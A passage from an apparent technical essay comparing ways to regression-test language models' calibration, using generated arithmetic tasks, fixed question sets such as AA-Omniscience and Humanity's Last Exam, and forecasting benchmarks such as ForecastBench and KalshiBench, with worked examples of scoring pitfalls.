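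They then tested the fine-tuned model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a single fixed confidence chosen to suit the training questions. The model was still underconfident on these questions, because GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on them and only 21% on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence was no better than the fixed one, with Brier scores of 0.155 and 0.153 respectively. A tester who used only one of these sets would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts, which is a good reason to use several generators.

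Lin and colleagues also tried smaller models, but these got so many questions wrong that always stating 0% confidence would have been reasonably well calibrated.

### Setting and resetting the difficulty

Tasks that a model always gets right have the same weakness, because the model can be perfectly calibrated on them by stating 100% every time. Accuracy therefore has to range from near 0 to near 1 across the difficulty settings. A model that has fallen back on stating 95% for every task looks perfectly calibrated at a setting where it is right 95% of the time, but it is overconfident by 45 points where it is right 50% of the time and by 90 points where it is right 5% of the time.

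Multiplication covers this range easily. When Bolton and colleagues limited replies to a few characters, leaving no room for written working, Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right, 18% of two-digit by three-digit products, and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit products. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested larger models from several companies. They measure difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. The load is 16 for 47 × 36 and 49 for 483 × 7,296. Accuracy fell as the load rose and was often close to zero at loads above 100.

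Balter and colleagues also give an approximation that explains the fall. If a calculation takes $N$ steps and each fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of a right answer is $(1-p)^N$. Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers needs $n^2$ single-digit products. The table counts only those steps and compares a model that gets 1% of them wrong with a later version that gets 0.1% wrong.

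| Digits in each number | Steps | Right answers, 1% of steps wrong | Right answers, 0.1% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 400 | 2% | 67% |
| 60 | 3,600 | 0% | 3% |

The earlier version's accuracy spans nearly the whole range as the setting goes from 2 to 20 digits. The later version is right at least two thirds of the time at every setting, so the test no longer includes tasks that are hard for it. At two digits, the later version could score almost perfectly by always stating 100% confidence.

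The tester can restore the range by adding settings with 40 and 60 digits, but should keep the old settings too. Each setting then has its own series of results, and the tester compares two versions only at settings where both have been tested. If the reference version is still available, the tester can run it on the new settings. If the provider has withdrawn it, the results at those settings start a new series. Averages over all settings from before and after the addition are not comparable, because the harder tasks would change the average even if the model had stayed the same.

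*NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, shows one way to choose the initial settings. Its developers adjusted each generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a target accuracy on the easy, medium and hard versions, with at least ten percentage points between neighbouring levels. In a regression test, the tester should do this only once, because adjusting the tasks for each new version would change the questions as well as the model. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, similarly uses one fixed group of AI systems to rank its tasks by difficulty.

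When tasks range widely in difficulty, a model can get a fair score by looking only at the length of the numbers. If it states 95% confidence for short numbers and 5% for long ones, it separates most of its right answers from its wrong ones. To test whether the model can do more than this, the tester has to compare tasks within a setting. Bolton and colleagues found that for numbers of the same length, accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. For example, 40 × 22 needs no carries, while 99 × 55 needs them in three columns. A model with a good sense of its own reliability should state less confidence on the second product if it makes more mistakes on products like it. Lin and colleagues ran a related check on GPT-3 and concluded that simple cues such as the size of the numbers could not explain how well calibrated its stated confidence was.

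### What stays fixed and what changes

Besides the prompt and the way of marking answers, the tester has to freeze the generator code, the parser and the sampling settings. Sampling settings control things such as how much randomness the model uses and how long it may reason. Changing them can have as much effect as changing the model. *REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a later paper on the collection by Lacombe and colleagues, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with two amounts of reasoning. On the 18 tasks where the model scored at least 0.90 with a high amount, it averaged 0.61 in its instant mode.

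Freezing a generator's code also requires freezing the software it relies on, because a new version of a library can turn the same seed into different tasks. Sileo and colleagues fix the versions of the software they depend on, distribute the outside programs in self-contained packages, and record fingerprints of how the generators behave. A tester can make a similar check by regenerating the tasks for an old seed and comparing them with saved copies. Multiplication tasks need only whole-number arithmetic and should be easy to run in ten years. Many planning and logic tasks are more fragile because they depend on outside solvers, which can run out of time or change between versions.

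Some changes are hard to avoid. A new model may write "about eighty percent" where the old one wrote "80", and the parser may fail to read it. The tester should save every reply in full. Then, if the parser or the verifier needs a correction, the tester can rerun the corrected program on the replies from all versions and continue the series. Sampling settings are a harder problem because the provider controls them. If the provider withdraws a setting, the tester can no longer repeat the old procedure exactly.

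The seed has to change for every run, and the tester records each seed so that others can reproduce the tasks. If the reference version is still available, it should attempt the same new tasks as the latest version, because otherwise one might get easier tasks by chance.

A new seed does not guarantee new tasks at the easiest settings. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so two runs of 1,000 different tasks each would share about 123 tasks. Bolton and colleagues could use every pair of that size. Multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit number allows 8.1 million pairs, so two runs of 1,000 would usually share none. The claim that a generator never runs out therefore holds only for hard multiplication, since for easy multiplication the generator works much like a fixed question set.

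### Answers that are themselves probabilities

In the multiplication test, the verifier can establish whether an answer is right, but not how likely the model was to get it right. Other tasks have a probability as their correct answer. Suppose someone picks one of two urns at random. One urn contains 70% red balls and the other 30%, and the rest are blue. The person draws four balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets three red and one blue. The probability that they came from the mostly red urn is

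$$\frac{0.7^3 \times 0.3}{0.7^3 \times 0.3 + 0.3^3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.1029}{0.1218} = \frac{49}{58} \approx 84.5\%$$

A generator can vary the contents of the urns and the number of draws. With these two urns, the answer depends only on how many more red balls than blue are drawn, so ten red and eight blue also give 84.5%. A model that relies on the share of red balls would probably give too low a probability in that case.

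The tester can check each reply to such a task on its own, whereas the multiplication test always needs a group of answers. For example, a model that answers 75% to the first urn question is 9.5 points too low.

Exact probabilities also reveal when a model states the same average confidence on every question, which ECE misses. For this reason, the experiments in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a mathematical paper about AI systems that need approval before they act, compare each stated probability with the true probability for that task.

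Urn questions, however, test reasoning about chance rather than self-knowledge, because the 84.5% is a fact about the urns. A model could apply the formula perfectly and still state 95% confidence in every product it gets wrong. A model that knows its limits well could also slip in the arithmetic and answer 74.5%. Urn questions therefore can't replace the multiplication test. To make them test self-knowledge too, the tester can also ask for the probability that the model's first answer is correct to within one percentage point. The verifier can then mark the first answer right or wrong and treat the second as a stated confidence like any other.

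*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LifeEval, a set of questions that combines features of both tests. The model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US lifespan data. The model can be confident of guessing within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, but it has little chance of guessing within one year when given only the person's sex. As in the multiplication test, the model states confidence in its own guess, but much of the uncertainty comes from how widely lifespans vary. The tester would have to freeze the lifespan data along with the code, because the correct probabilities depend on it.

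### Existing generators and their faults

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of over 100 task generators with verifiers, covering areas such as algebra, geometry, logic, graphs and games. The settings can change a task's difficulty, its structure or only its style, such as variable names. The style settings would let a tester check whether a model's confidence changes when only the presentation does.

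Accuracy in Reasoning Gym often changes sharply between the easy and hard settings. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model since replaced by newer ones, Stojanovski and colleagues report drops of 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks. A calibration test with only these two settings could have few tasks of medium difficulty, so the tester would need to add settings between them. Lacombe and colleagues make this easier by controlling each generator with a single difficulty number that can take any value. If a task needs a whole number of variables, the program rounds at random, so a value of 3.4 gives three variables in 60% of tasks and four in 40%.

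Stojanovski and colleagues designed their library for training models with RLVR. In one experiment, they trained a model to spell words backwards and gave it longer words whenever its accuracy passed 70%. This helped the model learn faster, but a regression test can't adjust its difficulty to the model's accuracy.

Few published generators score stated confidence. Reasoning Gym rewards right answers and correct formatting, while Balter and colleagues measure accuracy, as do Yang and colleagues. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* describes an open framework that can train models with a reward based on the Brier score, but it uses sets of questions instead of task generators. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* includes some arithmetic tasks from a seeded generator, but the questions in its release are fixed. CalibratedMath is still the clearest example of a generator that scores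 stated confidence. Adding stated confidence to an existing generator should take little work, since only the prompt, the parser and the score need to change.

It is harder to make sure that the generator and the verifier are correct. Using code to produce both the puzzles and the answers does not guarantee correctness, although Yang and colleagues claim 100% correctness for their puzzles on that basis. Sileo and colleagues had language models review the source code of several collections and attempt some of the easiest tasks, and people then examined the cases where a model's answer did not get full marks. They confirmed serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators and in nine generators from SynLogic, a collection of logic games. These counts do not rank the collections fairly, because Sileo and colleagues had been correcting their own collection throughout its development.

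For a task to have an exact answer, the generated problem, its wording, the stored answer and the scoring all have to agree. Sileo and colleagues found failures in each:

- SynLogic's generator for futoshiki, a number puzzle with "less than" and "greater than" signs, chose the signs at random without looking at the solution. With four signs, only about one stored solution in 16 satisfies them all.
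- A Reasoning Gym task on powers printed negative numbers without brackets. The model might see $-2^2$, which conventionally means −4, when the program had calculated $(-2)^2$, which is 4.
- A task on family relationships sometimes stored the relationship in the wrong direction, so that a daughter-in-law became a mother-in-law.
- A task about the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, gave full marks to any reply that was not empty.

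Faults like these can distort a regression test in either direction. In the Game of Life task, every reply counts as right, so an update that made the model state 100% confidence every time would look like an improvement.

A fault that marks right answers wrong distorts the comparison between two versions of a model, even if it affects the same share of tasks each time. Suppose the verifier rejects every answer on 10% of tasks. A calibrated model that is right half the time states 50% confidence on average but gets 45% of its answers accepted, so it looks overconfident by 5 points. A better version that is right 95% of the time and states 95% gets 85.5% accepted, so it looks overconfident by 9.5 points. Calibration appears to have worsened, although the only real change is that the model is right more often.

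Before the first run, a tester can reduce this risk by giving the verifier answers known to be right, wrong or badly formatted. The tester can also check by hand the easy tasks that strong models seem to get wrong, which is where Sileo and colleagues looked for faults. If a fault turns up later, the tester can remove the affected tasks from every version's results and mark the saved replies again.

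Some tasks have no exact verifier. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) counted a model's code as right if it passed the available tests. They warn that tests can be incomplete or wrong, and that some tests give different results for the same code on different runs. These errors affect measured calibration just as a human judge's errors do.

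Simple arithmetic carries less of this risk, and Sileo and colleagues do not list plain multiplication among the faulty tasks. Lacombe and colleagues, whose generators cover much more complicated problems, had already warned that subtle errors might remain despite checks by solvers, language models and people. Testers who want to cover more than arithmetic therefore have to put more effort into checking the tasks.

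## The case for fixed question sets

A question generator only works where a program can calculate the answer. Somebody has to look up and store the answers to questions like which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, or how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in an adult man. Supporters of fixed question sets argue that a test needs such questions because false confidence does most harm in subjects like law, medicine and history. A patient may act on a wrong answer about a drug. Mistakes in multiplying eight-digit numbers are less of a concern because people can use a calculator.

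A fixed set also lets the tester compare two versions on the same questions, even after the provider has withdrawn the reference version. The tester gives the new version the old questions and checks its answers against the saved ones. This shows exactly which answers changed, such as questions that the old version declined to answer and the new one gets wrong. Generated tasks allow this comparison only if the tester reuses the old seed, which makes them a fixed set too.

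The legal and medical questions above come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences with engineering and mathematics. The models ranked differently across these fields, which a test of arithmetic could not reveal. When the set appeared, Claude 4.1 Opus scored best in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall.

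### Right, wrong and declined answers

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative publications and to filter out questions that were ambiguous or too easy. The model under test gets no tools or documents. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model compares the reply with the stored answer. For the heating value of coal coke, the stored answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "28.0" counts as wrong, "25" counts as partly right, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

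If $c$ answers are right, $p$ partly right and $i$ wrong, and the model declines $a$ questions, the net score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

It runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share of them that it answered wrongly:

$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. This corresponds to a threshold of one half in the exam that Kalai and colleagues proposed. But the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so a model that answers only when it is at least 70% sure follows the instructions as well as one that answers at 50%, yet scores lower. An update can therefore change the net score by making the model more or less cautious, even if the model's knowledge of its own limits stays the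 same.

The latest results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show how much the two measures can differ. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% of questions and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it was right on about 59% of questions, wrong on about 5%, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

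The hallucination rate on its own is a poor measure for a regression test because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 30 out of 60, or 50%. After an update, it correctly answers 15 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. The rate is now 30 out of 45, or 67%, although the model gives no more wrong answers than before. A tester should record the count for each outcome.

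Scores vary little between repeated runs on the same question set. Jackson and colleagues ran the whole set ten times for a sample of models and got a standard deviation below 0.005. This seems to refer to a scale from −1 to 1, which would make the deviation less than half a point on the published scale. The net score also has a known loophole, since a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested. In practice, the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

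The set measures abstention, and none of these figures involves stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that how readily a model abstains is a poor guide to the confidence it states.

### Stated confidence on hard questions

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, made with the Center for AI Safety, does ask for stated confidence. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which range over mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a second model marks the answer, and Scale Labs computes a calibration error. The method is close to ECE, but it squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the root:

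$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

Large gaps therefore count for more. If a model has no gap on half its answers and a gap of 40 points on the other half, its ECE is 20 points and its error on this measure is 28.

When the exam appeared in early 2025, models were right on fewer than 10% of the questions and had calibration errors above 80 points. On Scale Labs' latest list, the most accurate model is right on 54.8% and has an error of 39 points. Higher accuracy could account for all of this drop, even if models stated the same confidence as before. A model that stated 94% confidence on every question and was right on 54.8% would also have an error of 39 points.

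The next two models on the list are more informative because their accuracy is almost the same, so differences in skill cannot explain the gap in their calibration. One is right on 46.5% of questions with an error of 20, and the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is right on 46.4% with an error of 51. The error is always at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the better calibrated model's average confidence must be 67% or less. Gemini's figures match those of a model whose confidence is about 97% on every question.

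The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident, because they accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed on it. Suppose a calibrated model states 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and the examiner keeps only the 300 it missed. If the model gives the same answers again, it states 70% and gets none right, which is a calibration error of 70 points. The organisers didn't use newer models to select questions, so the effect on those models should be weaker. This difference may explain some of the fall in calibration error since 2025, but nobody can tell how much from the published scores. For a regression test, the safest comparison is between two versions that both came after the selection.

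Human experts can also answer a fixed set, so their results can be compared with the model's. Few testers could pay radiologists to read new scans for every run, but with a fixed set they only have to pay them once. RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, contains 200 radiology cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the lab gave these cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each diagnosis comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" scores zero. A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong.

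The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and it came much closer to the radiologists on accuracy alone. The researchers think several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a person.

The scoring has a weakness, however, if the penalty equals the reward at every level of confidence, as this description suggests. With $s$ points at stake and a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

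$$p\,s-(1-p)\,s = s\,(2p-1)$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this grows with $s$. A doctor or model that is 60% sure therefore scores best by claiming full confidence, so the rule isn't proper. It serves its purpose of penalizing confident guesses that are mostly wrong, but an update that turned every 60% into full confidence would raise the score. To use these cases for a regression test, a tester could keep the scans and the radiologists' answers, ask for a probability instead, and apply the Brier score.

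### Comparisons that developers publish

Developers report on honesty in system cards, the testing documents released with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares successive models on SimpleQA, the company's own public set of short factual questions. Without web access, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined almost none. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined about half. The new model is slightly less accurate, but its net score under the AA-Omniscience formula would be about −4, against −51 for the old one.

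Hallucination rates have moved in both directions in more recent models. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1 because the model more often refuses to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Grok 4.5 answers more questions correctly than its predecessor but also hallucinates significantly more. A table of right answers would not show either change in hallucination rate.

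Outsiders can check such comparisons only in part. Anyone can run SimpleQA on two models as long as the provider still offers both. If the results differ from the published ones, the cause may be the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the grading, or a difference between the tested and released versions of a model. Even if the results match, either model may have seen the questions in training. The developer also decides which tests go into the document, and can leave out one on which the new model did worse.

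### When the questions change

A tester who uses a generator can raise the difficulty and keep the old settings. A tester who uses a fixed set has to replace questions to make the test harder, and eventually this becomes necessary. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its overall index because models were getting nearly every question right.

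Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models then scored lower, although none of them had changed. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable, but somebody who followed only the scores would have thought that most models got worse that month.

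An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right and 1,500 wrong, and declines 900, for a net score of 35. The company then removes 2,000 questions that the model always gets right. The model now has 1,600 right and 1,500 wrong out of 4,000, and its net score falls to 2.5. Its hallucination rate stays at 62.5%, because that rate is calculated only from wrong and declined answers. Removing easy questions could therefore leave hallucination rates comparable over time, but adding new ones would not, and Artificial Analysis did both.

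The grading can also change. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new grading model for AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, in an update that also revised a banking test. Most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. The index averages several tests, so scores on a single test may have changed more. The tester can make old and new scores comparable again by regrading the saved replies, as with a corrected parser.

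Wrong stored answers, like a faulty verifier, distort the comparison more as models improve. Correcting them makes the test more accurate but changes the series again. Humanity's Last Exam continues to correct its answers and has had a rolling version alongside the original since 2025.

Some stored answers go out of date. If a law changes and a new model version confidently gives the new rule, the grader marks the answer wrong, and newer knowledge looks like lost calibration. Jackson and colleagues reduce this risk by writing years and version numbers into the questions. They rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, though their reason was that it depended on one particular source. They also plan to keep updating the set with recent facts, which suits people choosing a model today but not those comparing it with last year's.

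Replacing the question list does less damage if the tester runs every model version still available on both the old list and the new one. The same is true of changing a generator's difficulty settings.

### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes a small part of AA-Omniscience, 10% in the original version, and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on it. Models that had memorised the public questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. When the revised set appeared, Artificial Analysis compared the two parts across 86 models. The net scores had a correlation of 0.991 and averaged 0.2 points lower on the public part.

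A high correlation alone would not rule out memorisation, because the correlation would stay the same if every model gained ten points on the public questions. The mean difference rules out a general gain of that size, but it does not rule out a large gain by a single model. If one model gained 20 points, the average over 86 models would rise by only 0.23 points.

A bigger problem with reading the result as evidence against memorisation is that the models could hardly have memorised the new public questions. Artificial Analysis had just removed the 600 questions that were already public, and the 86 models had presumably finished training before the new ones appeared. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues also picked public questions on which models scored about the same as on the full set. If Artificial Analysis chose the new ones in the same way, that selection produced much of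 the agreement.

The comparison shows that the public part is a good stand-in for the whole, at least for overall scores. The original public part had 600 questions across 42 topics, or only about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it for single subjects. The comparison also provides a baseline. If a model trained in 2027 does much better on the public part than on the private part, memorisation will be a likely explanation.

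Humanity's Last Exam has private questions too, but Scale Labs reports no results on them. One advantage of its public questions is that outsiders could search them for mistakes. Scale Labs paid people to report mistakes until March 2025 and removed the errors they correctly identified. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can search the private part of AA-Omniscience for mistakes, so users have to trust the company's own checks of the stored answers.

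## The case for questions about events that have not happened yet

Questions about future events can be made public without leaking the answers, because the answers do not exist yet. Anyone can read a question about next month's inflation rate and, when the figure comes out, check how the model did.

Supporters also argue that these questions test judgement about the world. To estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, a model has to weigh incomplete evidence and allow for surprises. A user who asks whether a building project will finish on time wants the same kind of estimate, and no generator can supply a verifier for it.

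Earlier researchers asked models about events that had already happened but were too recent for the models to have seen. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench* that such questions go stale because every new model has more recent training data. The training cutoff dates that developers report are also estimates, and later training can add newer facts.

A forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen, which converts easily into confidence in an answer. Forecasting a 30% chance of a rate cut is the same as answering "no" with 70% confidence. If the bank does not cut rates, the Brier score is 0.09 either way.

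### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every night a program collects new questions and the outcomes of old ones. Some questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The program uses fixed templates to build others from public databases. One of these asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average.

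A new round starts every two weeks. Each round has had 250 market questions and 250 database questions since an update in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each database question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

The program scores database forecasts as their dates arrive. For market questions that are still open, it uses the squared difference between the model's forecast and the crowd's latest probability as a provisional score. If the model states 60% and the crowd 70%, the provisional score is 0.01. If the event then happens, the final score is 0.16.

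The two scores are closer in meaning than they look from these numbers. If the crowd's probability is $p$ and the model states $c$, the provisional score is $(c-p)^2$. If $p$ is right, this is the only part of the expected Brier score that the model can influence, so scoring against a good crowd removes the luck of the outcome. But a model that forecasts better than the crowd looks worse than it is until the question closes.

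In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it. The comparison is also limited because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute plans to survey them again in autumn 2026. More direct evidence came in September, when an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The tournament is open to both people and machines, and the win was reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence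 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results concern accuracy, and a regression test for calibration would need a different set-up. Cassi's entry searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, so a change in its score could come from the search or the combination. It would be better to give a single model a fixed prompt and no tools. ForecastBench ranks models used this way separately, but the institute plans to retire that ranking, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data. Metaculus (2026) launched a similar ranking with one standard prompt in its FutureEval benchmark.

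The tester should also withhold the market price, which ForecastBench includes in the prompts for its main ranking. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Prices are usually accurate, so a model that copies them looks well calibrated even if its own judgement is poor or an update has damaged it. The institute runs its own models with and without the price. On its scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, Dominus found typical scores of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 71.

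Critics doubt that all the questions test judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench has included questions on the ratings of chess players. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' complaint that many questions reward access to data about weather, sports and finance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the examples are real. A tester could leave such questions out, but would then have fewer questions.

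### KalshiBench and a misread number

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) measured calibration directly with KalshiBench, a test of 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. The questions all closed in October or November 2025, after the stated end of the five tested models' training data. Each model answered yes or no and rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

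Besides ECE, Nel calculated the Brier skill score, which compares a model with someone who always states the overall share of events that happened:

$$1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}$$

Here $\bar y$ is that share, about 40%, so the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.24. A positive skill score means the model did better than the constant forecast. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive score, with a Brier score of 0.227.

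Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE at its highest reasoning setting. The counts in his tables suggest another explanation. A model that gives "yes" a 20% chance should answer "no" and report a confidence of 20, so the number of "no" answers should roughly match the number of confidence values below 50.

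| Model | Right | "No" answers | Confidences below 50 | ECE | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | −0.446 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | −0.407 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | −0.799 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer, so a "no" at 90% confidence was scored as a 90% chance of "yes". If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, which makes it overconfident by about 15 points. That is still poor, but much better than the reported ECE of 0.395 suggests. The other models' answers and numbers also mismatch, to different degrees. Claude has the smallest mismatch and the best ECE, and GPT-5.2 has the largest mismatch and the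 worst ECE.

The ranking may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the prompt more than their calibration. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of extended reasoning, because Nel did not test any model both with and without it. He labels Qwen and Kimi as reasoning models but not DeepSeek, and all three had about the same ECE. In a regression test, an update that changed how a model interpreted the request could produce a large false alarm. The tester can guard against this by comparing each number with the answer next to it.

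### Waiting for the answers

A tester can get results from generated tasks the same day, but forecasting questions take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute waits 50 days before it adds a model to ForecastBench's main ranking, because its analysis showed that earlier estimates are unreliable. GPT-5 entered ForecastBench on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear in the ranking on 20 October. A preliminary ranking based only on database questions is available after about ten days. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), the gap between forecast and check was about 240 days, long enough for a provider to replace a model more than once. Sequential tests, which let a tester stop as soon as the evidence is clear, can reduce the number of forecasts needed, but the tester must still wait for the events to happen.

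Scoring only the questions that close early introduces a bias. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events happening within a year, and 30 of them happen, spread evenly over the year. After 50 days, about four questions have closed, all as "yes", because a question can't close as "no" until the year is over. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts on the closed questions look far too low. The tester can avoid this by using questions that all close on a fixed date, or by scoring the open ones provisionally.

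Some forecasting companies rerun their systems on past events, giving them only information from before the outcome. This removes the wait but brings back the risk that the underlying model's training data includes the outcome. Questions can also be about events in a simulated world, as in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), but these are closer to generated tasks and don't test judgement about the real world.

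### Questions that change in difficulty

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets different Brier scores in different months. If every question in March has a true probability of 90% or 10%, its expected score is 0.09. If every question in June has a true probability of 60% or 40%, its expected score is 0.24. Someone who tested one version in March and another in June would see a large apparent regression even if the two versions were identical.

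ForecastBench adjusts each score by subtracting an estimate of the question's difficulty. For market questions in the main ranking, that estimate is the squared error of the market price. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their market questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative adjusted score means they did better than the market.

Database questions have no market price, so the institute estimates difficulty from the forecasts themselves. In this kind of model, forecaster $i$ has the following Brier score on question $j$:

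$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the forecaster's general level of error, $\gamma_j$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. If everyone does badly on a question, a high $\gamma_j$ accounts for it. Two forecasters with no questions in common can still be compared through others who share questions with each of them. Bastani and colleagues say that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on models that share questions with both.

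To produce the published score, the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect. Dominus calculates that this average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. As a result, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. A tester should therefore compare adjusted scores rather than published ones.

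The published scale is also not a proper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed otherwise in the original version of *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* but withdrew the claim in March 2026. On a single question, the score depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated confidence. Tan and colleagues found the same fault in a rival to RLCR.

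The adjustment for market questions also overcorrects. Dominus found that when the market's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. If a round contains harder questions, the average forecaster's adjusted score therefore improves without any improvement in forecasting. The adjusted score, like any Brier score, also still mixes calibration with skill.

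The alternative is to give both versions the same open questions on the same day. If the old version states $c_1$ and the new one $c_2$, the difference between their Brier scores is

$$(c_2-y)^2-(c_1-y)^2=(c_2-c_1)(c_2+c_1-2y)$$

The difficulty term cancels, and questions on which the versions agree add nothing to the difference in score. Suppose the old version states 70% and the new one 90%. The new version's score is better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it does not. If the true chance is 70%, the new version scores 0.04 worse on average, which is the square of its 20-point error. The tester can see on the first day that the forecasts have changed, but still has to wait for the outcomes to know which version is better.

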